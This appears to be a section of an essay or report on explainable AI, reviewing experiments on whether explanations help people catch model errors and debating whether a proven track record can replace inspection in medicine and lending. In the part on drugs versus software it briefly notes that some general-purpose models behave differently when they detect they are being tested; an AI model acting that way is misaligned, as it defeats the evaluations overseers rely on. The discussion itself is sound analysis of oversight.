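A faithful explanation protects people only if its readers notice when the reasons are bad. The argument from incompleteness assumes they will. The pneumonia researchers did spot the asthma rule, but they had time to study their model. A loan officer or a doctor usually sees one recommendation at a time and has to act on it. Researchers have tested the assumption by giving people the same advice with and without explanations and comparing their decisions.

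### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests of interpretability by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real job or part of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while researchers count the errors the doctors find. This gives the best evidence that an explanation works in that job, but experts' time is expensive, and the result may not apply to another hospital or decision. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.

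Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to reverse a decision. These experiments can test whether people understand an explanation, for example when they have only a few seconds to read it, but they cannot show that a surgeon who understands it will stop a bad cut.

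Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs in a scorecard, and show that their method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people can use models of that type. Without those experiments, nobody knows whether a shorter scorecard is more useful.

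Experiments with people are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with human participants. Some of the others may have used an existing method without claiming that it helps anyone, so the share is probably higher among papers that do make that claim.

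### Clear models and overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

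In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, as supporters of clear models would expect. But they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate on average.

The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a large error. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known sale price. On average, people who worked without a model came closest to the sale price, and people who saw the weights were furthest from it.

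The result held in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical American levels. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned there was a model, and the difference between clear and opaque models disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

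Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, the version that displayed eight weights produced the least accurate estimates on ordinary apartments, which fits this account. But the participants were not property experts and used the model for only a few minutes. A loan officer who had worked with one scorecard for years might notice more.

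### Right advice and wrong advice

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation could therefore raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI.

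Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or argued for an answer to the logic question.

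On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the AI's explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any of the tasks, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

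Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, the officer accepts 90% of the right ones and overrules half of the wrong ones, making 86 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 95% of the right ones but overrules only 40% of the wrong ones. The total rises to 89.5, but the officer catches four mistakes instead of five. Some positive results cannot rule this out. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct.

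A trial led by Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Without AI they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

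The clinicians also saw advice from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but to recognise it, a clinician had to work out from a coloured patch over a bone that the model was responding to the patient's age.

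### Newer trials and reviews

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 found that the average benefit of explanations is close to zero. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09. A gain of 0.09 means that the average person given an explanation does better than about 54% of people given only the advice.

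Even 0.09 may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk. The smaller gain is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Haag found no reliable difference between explanations that show the weight of each input, give similar examples or describe counterfactuals.

This doesn't seem to change much with experience. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

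Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose rather than with a heatmap. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes an experiment in which 156 volunteers screened 48 entries in a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some also saw its reasons. People with AI help were 19% more likely to make the choice GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than those who worked alone, but the written reasons brought no further improvement. Whether volunteers agreed with GPT-4 depended partly on how persuasive its reasons were.

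In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The largest review, their *AutoAnalysis* (2026), is slightly more favourable to explanations. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents selected and analysed. As in the 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations.

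Vaccaro and colleagues call that last finding exploratory, because studies with explanations may also differ in their tasks or participants. The finding is also about gains over people working alone, and those gains would rise if explanations merely led people to accept more good advice. The newer evidence therefore changes the earlier conclusion little. AI advice often helps people, but adding an explanation does little on average, and few of these studies show that explanations help people find errors.

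### Why people miss bad reasons

Explanations can encourage over-reliance, which means accepting advice that one should have rejected. This happens because people treat a plausible reason as a sign that the answer is right, although a model can give plausible reasons for wrong answers too. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that an explanation also directs people's search, because it condenses the case into a few points chosen by the model and people then look for evidence that fits them. Under time pressure or heavy mental load, this can make errors harder to notice.

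More information doesn't necessarily counteract this. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that in some studies, people had a higher mental load or worked more slowly when they received explanations, particularly several types at once. The apartment experiments suggest that this extra load can make people look less closely at the case.

Checking also takes time, and errors take longer to find as a model improves. Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation properly. Even if the officer catches every error, finding one takes an average of 200 minutes when the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, when it is wrong in 1%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive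 to motivate people to oversee it.

Some people would rather not see a model's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and allocate a real $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

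Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations. This gap almost disappeared when the explanations could not involve race or gender. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, because an explanation might have forced people to choose between their bonus and treating the borrowers fairly.

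People can also trust a model too little. In an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown describes research suggesting that people who can see how an algorithm works may second-guess it more. Second-guessing helps when the algorithm is wrong, but in the apartment experiments people often made a good prediction worse by adjusting it.

### When explanations help

According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, how much an explanation helps depends largely on whether it lets people check the answer. A loan officer can check a reason such as "two late payments in March" in a minute, but can't quickly check a list of 40 weighted inputs.

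People also respond to bad reasons they can recognise immediately. Chan's participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being women or non-White. This supports the assumption behind inspection, at least for reasons that are stated plainly and that people already know are wrong. Jabbour's clinicians, by contrast, had to infer the bias from a picture.

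An explanation can be valuable when combined with something only the reader knows. In another of Chan's experiments, an AI rated a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the AI had wrongly counted the gap against the borrower, but the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning, so lenders may have to train staff to combine explanations with what they know.

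Being told the right answer after each case may help too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review. When people received explanations but were never told the right answers, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, the combination tended to do better, by 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range included zero.

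Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still had no measurable benefit beyond that of the confidence figure. In lending, feedback would be hard to provide anyway, because a borrower may default years after the decision.

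Employers can more easily change the order in which people work, for example by having a doctor or loan officer record a judgement before seeing the model's advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce over-reliance. A separate program could flag unusual cases, as the warning did in the apartment experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internal workings until the user asks for them.

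Developers are better placed to benefit from explanations than people who use a model case by case. They can spend days on one suspicious rule, test it on many cases and correct it for every later decision, whereas a loan officer who overrules a recommendation changes only one decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, saw from their own model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment to exploit the flaw. Many of their participants saw the same weights on the screen and still gave estimates too close to the model's inflated price.

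## Is inspection necessary if a system has proved reliable?

If explanations help people so little in catching errors, a hospital might do better to put its effort into clinical trials. Doctors already accept many drugs on the basis of trial results, and some philosophers and computer scientists think they should accept AI systems on the same basis.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) sets out the inference that if doctors can be justified in prescribing a drug without knowing how it works, or why it harms some patients and not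 others, they can also be justified in relying on an AI that is generally reliable.

London also argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, so a blanket preference for simpler models, without concrete assurance of some other benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Bjerring and Busch accept that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the machine's.

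Medical history also gives reasons to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the disease returning. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in a large American trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancers and deaths than the control group.

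London's side can answer the pneumonia case in the same way. The rule linking asthma with lower risk was dangerous only when used to decide whom to send home. Nobody had tested that use, and a trial could have exposed the danger. But the trial would have done so by harming patients with asthma, whereas the researchers found the problem by reading the rule, before anyone was sent home.

### Interpretability as a means to other ends

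Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature provides it. An account of how a network reached its output may not be what people want anyway. Krishnan compares it to someone who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper).

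Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and can often achieve that another way. The lending research offers some support for this, because the automated searches described earlier found models with smaller gaps between groups without anyone having to understand why the original model was unequal.

The argument works best when people can measure the outcome they want. The two lenders had identical approval and default figures, although one's model relied on postcode and the other's on debt. Only someone who knew which input caused the gap could say whether it was justified. When nobody has managed to write down a goal, the argument from incompleteness still gives people a reason to inspect the model. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

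In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) ask for justification instead of explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. An American appeal court, for example, judges whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover the judge's true motives. Likewise, a hospital that allocates donated organs by algorithm should be able to give morally persuasive reasons for the resulting pattern of allocation. Knowing how the algorithm computed each ranking would not provide those reasons. In their view, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

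Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system is not enough for trust. They imagine a transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the rule would trust it less. But the example also shows the value of inspection. So few patients drive red sports cars that the overall figures would barely change, and people who could not read the rule might go on trusting it.

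A justification written afterwards can also hide the real cause of a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but the applicant's debts would also have justified refusal, the lender can give a sound justification without mentioning the postcode.

### The legal case against explanations

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) ask why the law makes decision-makers give reasons, and whether explanations of AI decisions serve the same purposes. They find four purposes. Having to give reasons makes a judge or official decide more carefully. The reasons also help the losing side challenge the decision, show respect for the people involved as capable of reasoning, and make the decision-maker's authority easier to accept.

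Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations aimed at the people affected by an AI decision serve the first three purposes poorly. A model does not spend longer on a decision when another program will later explain its output, and it has no reputation to protect. The usual tools produce clues that an expert must interpret, such as charts of Shapley values, which most applicants could not read. The company that supplies the explanation may also be the applicant's opponent in a dispute.

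Explanations do suit the fourth purpose, and this worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues most. A fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a bad decision. The researchers cite work in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong or nonsensical answers.

The experiments on over-reliance support this last point. The argument about the first two purposes is weaker. People choose the model, its inputs and the menu of reasons, and a duty to give accurate reasons can make them more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect any such effect to be small, but the Earnest settlement obliges a lender to check the accuracy of every reason it sends. An applicant can also dispute a wrongly recorded late payment without understanding the model.

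### Experts who cannot explain themselves

*A recipe to save lives* (Sorensen, 2018) describes how Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote a "2" and asked what made it a two. Hinton said he could show people a "2" with none of the features they named. He thinks radiologists also reach their conclusions without knowing exactly how. If so, a ban on decisions that nobody can fully explain would rule out much of medicine.

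Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, replies that hardly anyone who makes this argument acts on it, because they still ask other people to explain themselves. A researcher at a conference in California can say why they submitted a paper and how they expected that to lead to the trip. Such an explanation draws on knowledge of how the world works, which a linear model lacks even though anyone can read its weights. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* adds that patients can talk with a doctor and ask about the parts of a decision that matter most to them.

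Hospitals, however, decide whether to trust surgeons mainly by checking their qualifications, supervising their early operations and counting complications, rather than by asking them to describe their own thinking. This favours judging an AI by its record too. But hospitals also know a great deal about people in general. A surgeon who has operated safely on 200 patients almost certainly isn't recognising the cystic duct by the clamp beside it, whereas a network with the same record might be. Copies of a network also share its faults, so one hidden error could affect every hospital that installs the software.

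### A surgeon with a 90% cure rate

In 2020 Hinton illustrated the objection to requiring inspection with a hypothetical cancer patient, who must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. Among 1,000 patients, choosing the human over the AI would mean 100 fewer cures.

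Mayo (2022), a philosopher of statistics, replies in *The AI/ML Wars* that the answer depends partly on where the success rates come from, since the most difficult patients may go to the human. In the following invented example, each surgeon treats 1,000 patients:

| | Easier cases cured | Harder cases cured | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 846 of 900 (94%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 90% |
| Human surgeon | 480 of 500 (96%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80% |

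The human has a higher success rate with each kind of patient but a lower one overall. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning patients to surgeons by chance. With about 200 patients in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90% and 80%.

Even a good trial reveals little about kinds of patient who rarely take part in it. Suppose the AI cures 90% of familiar cases but only 40% of unfamiliar ones, such as people with unusual anatomy, while the human cures 80% of both. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the AI's overall cure rate is

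0.9 × (1 − *u*) + 0.4 × *u* = 0.9 − 0.5*u*.

The AI's cure rate equals the human's 80% when *u*, the share of unfamiliar patients, is 0.2. If 30% of patients were unfamiliar, the AI would cure 750 out of 1,000 and the human would still cure 800. If only 2% of the patients in the trial were unfamiliar, the AI's group of 200 would include about four of them, too few to measure how much its cure rate falls for such patients.

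The dispute is therefore about how far the measured rate holds for later patients. If the AI's rate fell only to 70% on unfamiliar cases, it would keep its advantage until half of all patients were unfamiliar. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote likewise treats opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it. A doctor interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?*, a study of AI in intensive care, said that everybody would be happy with a black box that works, but not once it stopped working or people used it for cases it wasn't meant for.

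A hospital could also divide patients between the human surgeon and the network. If 20% of cases were unfamiliar, and staff could recognise them beforehand and send them to the human, the two together would cure 880 of 1,000 patients, 80 more than either alone. Inspection could help staff recognise these cases, because if they knew that the network relied on a clamp, they would know which patients to send to the human. But a trial across more hospitals might reveal the same weakness without inspection.

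### Testing values with a few questions

A cure rate measures success at only one goal. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) propose a way to check, without inspecting how a robot computes its decisions, whether it weighs several goals acceptably. The check consists of a small number of questions that a person could put to any robot, and they compare it to a driving test.

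They represent a person's values as a reward for each state *s* that the robot might reach:

*R*(*s*) = **w**·*f*(*s*).

Here *f*(*s*) is a list of features of the state, and **w** is a list of weights showing how much the person cares about each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The robot has its own weights. It is exactly aligned if, from every starting state, it earns as much reward, measured by the person's weights, as any robot could.

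In an invented surgical example, the two features are the percentage of a tumour that the robot removes and the percentage of feeling that the patient loses in one hand. The patient's weights are 1 and −2. The robot's weights, *a* and *b*, are unknown, but the tester can ask which of two outcomes the robot ranks higher:

1. Removing the whole tumour with a 20% loss of feeling, or removing 90% with no loss. The patient scores these 60 and 90 and prefers the second. A robot that agrees must have 10*a* + 20*b* < 0.
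2. Removing the whole tumour with a 10% loss of feeling, or removing 60% with no loss. The patient scores these 80 and 60 and prefers the first. A robot that agrees must have 40*a* + 10*b* > 0.

Each answer rules out half of all possible pairs of weights. If a robot gives both of the patient's answers, its weights must favour removing the tumour and treat a point of lost feeling as between half and four times as important as a point of tumour. The patient's own ratio, two, lies inside this range.

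Whether two questions are enough depends on the choices the robot will face. If removing another 10% of the tumour meant losing 10% of the feeling, the patient would say no, but a robot with weights of 1 and −0.6 would go ahead. The tester would need another question to exclude that robot. Brown and colleagues show how to calculate the full set of inequalities for a given environment and drop the redundant ones. In a small simulated world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two questions were enough.

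If the robot's weights satisfy every inequality, every plan that is best by those weights is also best by the person's. The inequalities are strict to exclude a robot that is indifferent between outcomes and might do the right thing only by luck. Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify alignment, within a chosen margin, across infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards. This requires a tester who can design both environments and see the robot's entire plan in each.

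The guarantee assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses the actions that are best by its own weights, so its answers in the test show how it will act elsewhere. The robot and the person must also share a known list of features. If the developer left feeling in the hand off the list, no test question could cover it, and a robot that ignored it could pass. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex, including ones a neural network has learned, and that some robots can detect when a feature is missing and ask for help.

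Real robots may not meet these assumptions, and someone may have to look inside a robot to find out whether it does. SRT-H learned to imitate demonstrations, so it has no stated reward and may not act as if it had a consistent one. If a tester can only ask what action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them had only six questions. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

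### Accuracy and patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues answer the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. A doctor has to interpret the output and decide what to do. Experts who see an algorithm make even a minor mistake often reject its advice, especially if they find the algorithm opaque. They do so even when following the advice would give better results.

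For example, suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. A black box is right 90% of the time, but they follow it in only 30% of cases. A readable model is right 85% of the time, and they follow it in 80% of cases. If they are no more likely to follow the advice when it is right than when it is wrong, they will be right 83% of the time with the black box and 84% with the readable model. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice. They also cite Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate.

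Trials could settle much of this. Mayo quotes a 2021 article co-written by Babic and Cohen that urges regulators to focus more on clinical trials and on how an AI system performs in the hands of its intended users. Such a trial would count the cases in which doctors ignored good advice. Since explanations have rarely improved people's decisions in experiments, the readable model might gain less than in the example. The reply also matters less for a robot that operates by itself, because no doctor interprets each output before the robot acts. Yet in a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous algorithms, but not for medical AI in general.

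### Do people have a right to reasons?

Some critics think people are owed reasons however accurate a system is. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that medicine involves relationships between people as well as cures, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment. An essay on a BMJ blog draws on Kant's idea that treating people as persons means respecting their capacity to reason. In its example, an algorithm classifies a patient as ineligible for chemotherapy because the treatment would not prolong life, although it would improve the patient's remaining quality of life. Even if the survival prediction is correct, the decision does not take into account what the patient values.

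Patients may still care more about results than explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. The patient in Hinton's example could reasonably accept an unexplained operation for a better chance of a cure, because the patient both takes the risk and receives the benefit. A refused loan applicant did not choose the model, and the refusal protects the lender, so the applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation, even if the model is more accurate than any loan officer.

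The claim is also strong when doctors want to stop treatment and the family objects. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, such disputes often arise because it is unclear whether the doctors think the treatment cannot work or are rationing it. Even an accurate survival forecast does not show which reason they have, but the doctors know their reason and can explain it without understanding the network. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know which facts counted against the application, and the lender can find that out only by examining or testing the model.

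### How drugs differ from software

A drug such as aspirin does not change after its trial, although drugs' effects vary between patients and antibiotics stop working as bacteria evolve. But a developer may update a robot's software after its trial, and the results then describe a version that nobody uses any more.

Some general-purpose models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do. The comparison with aspirin is more persuasive for a network like SRT-H's, which turns images and short instructions into movements and has little scope to detect a trial.

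Babic and colleagues add that people trust paracetamol, whose mechanism is still not fully understood, largely because they trust the institutions behind it. Those institutions run large trials, and the public believes the regulator wants to protect patients. A hospital that asks patients to trust an unexplained robot because of its past results would need similar institutions to vouch for those results.

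### When a record is enough

A system's record is the best guide to its future performance when circumstances are stable. Software that sorts letters by postcode will process much the same handwriting next month as this month. A lender whose system proved reliable during years of economic growth has less reason to expect it to stay reliable in a recession.

Feedback must also arrive soon enough to show when the record no longer applies. A misdirected letter usually comes to light within days. But if a lender with a faulty model makes 4,000 loans a month and defaults take a year to appear, it will make 48,000 loans before it sees the first evidence of the fault. If doctors count patients as cured after five years without cancer, a robot that treats 1,000 people a year will have operated on 5,000 before any can be counted as cured. By then the developer will probably have replaced the software.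 Severed nerves show up much sooner, so a hospital could establish the robot's record on those first.

Limiting the harm from each error matters more when feedback is slower. One of the intensive-care doctors described anaesthesia monitors that turn brain activity into a single number using a patented method nobody in the room can examine. A skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw recording, which offers some protection if the number is wrong. But if an autonomous robot cuts an artery, the surgeon may have no time to correct the mistake.

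Finally, people have to agree on what counts as success, as they do for aircraft collision avoidance. Hinton's cure rate is a less complete measure, because a cured patient with a numb hand counts as a success. If a lender's model has predicted repayment well, the lender can use that record to forecast its losses. To defend its loan refusals as fair, it would also need to know which inputs the model relies on.
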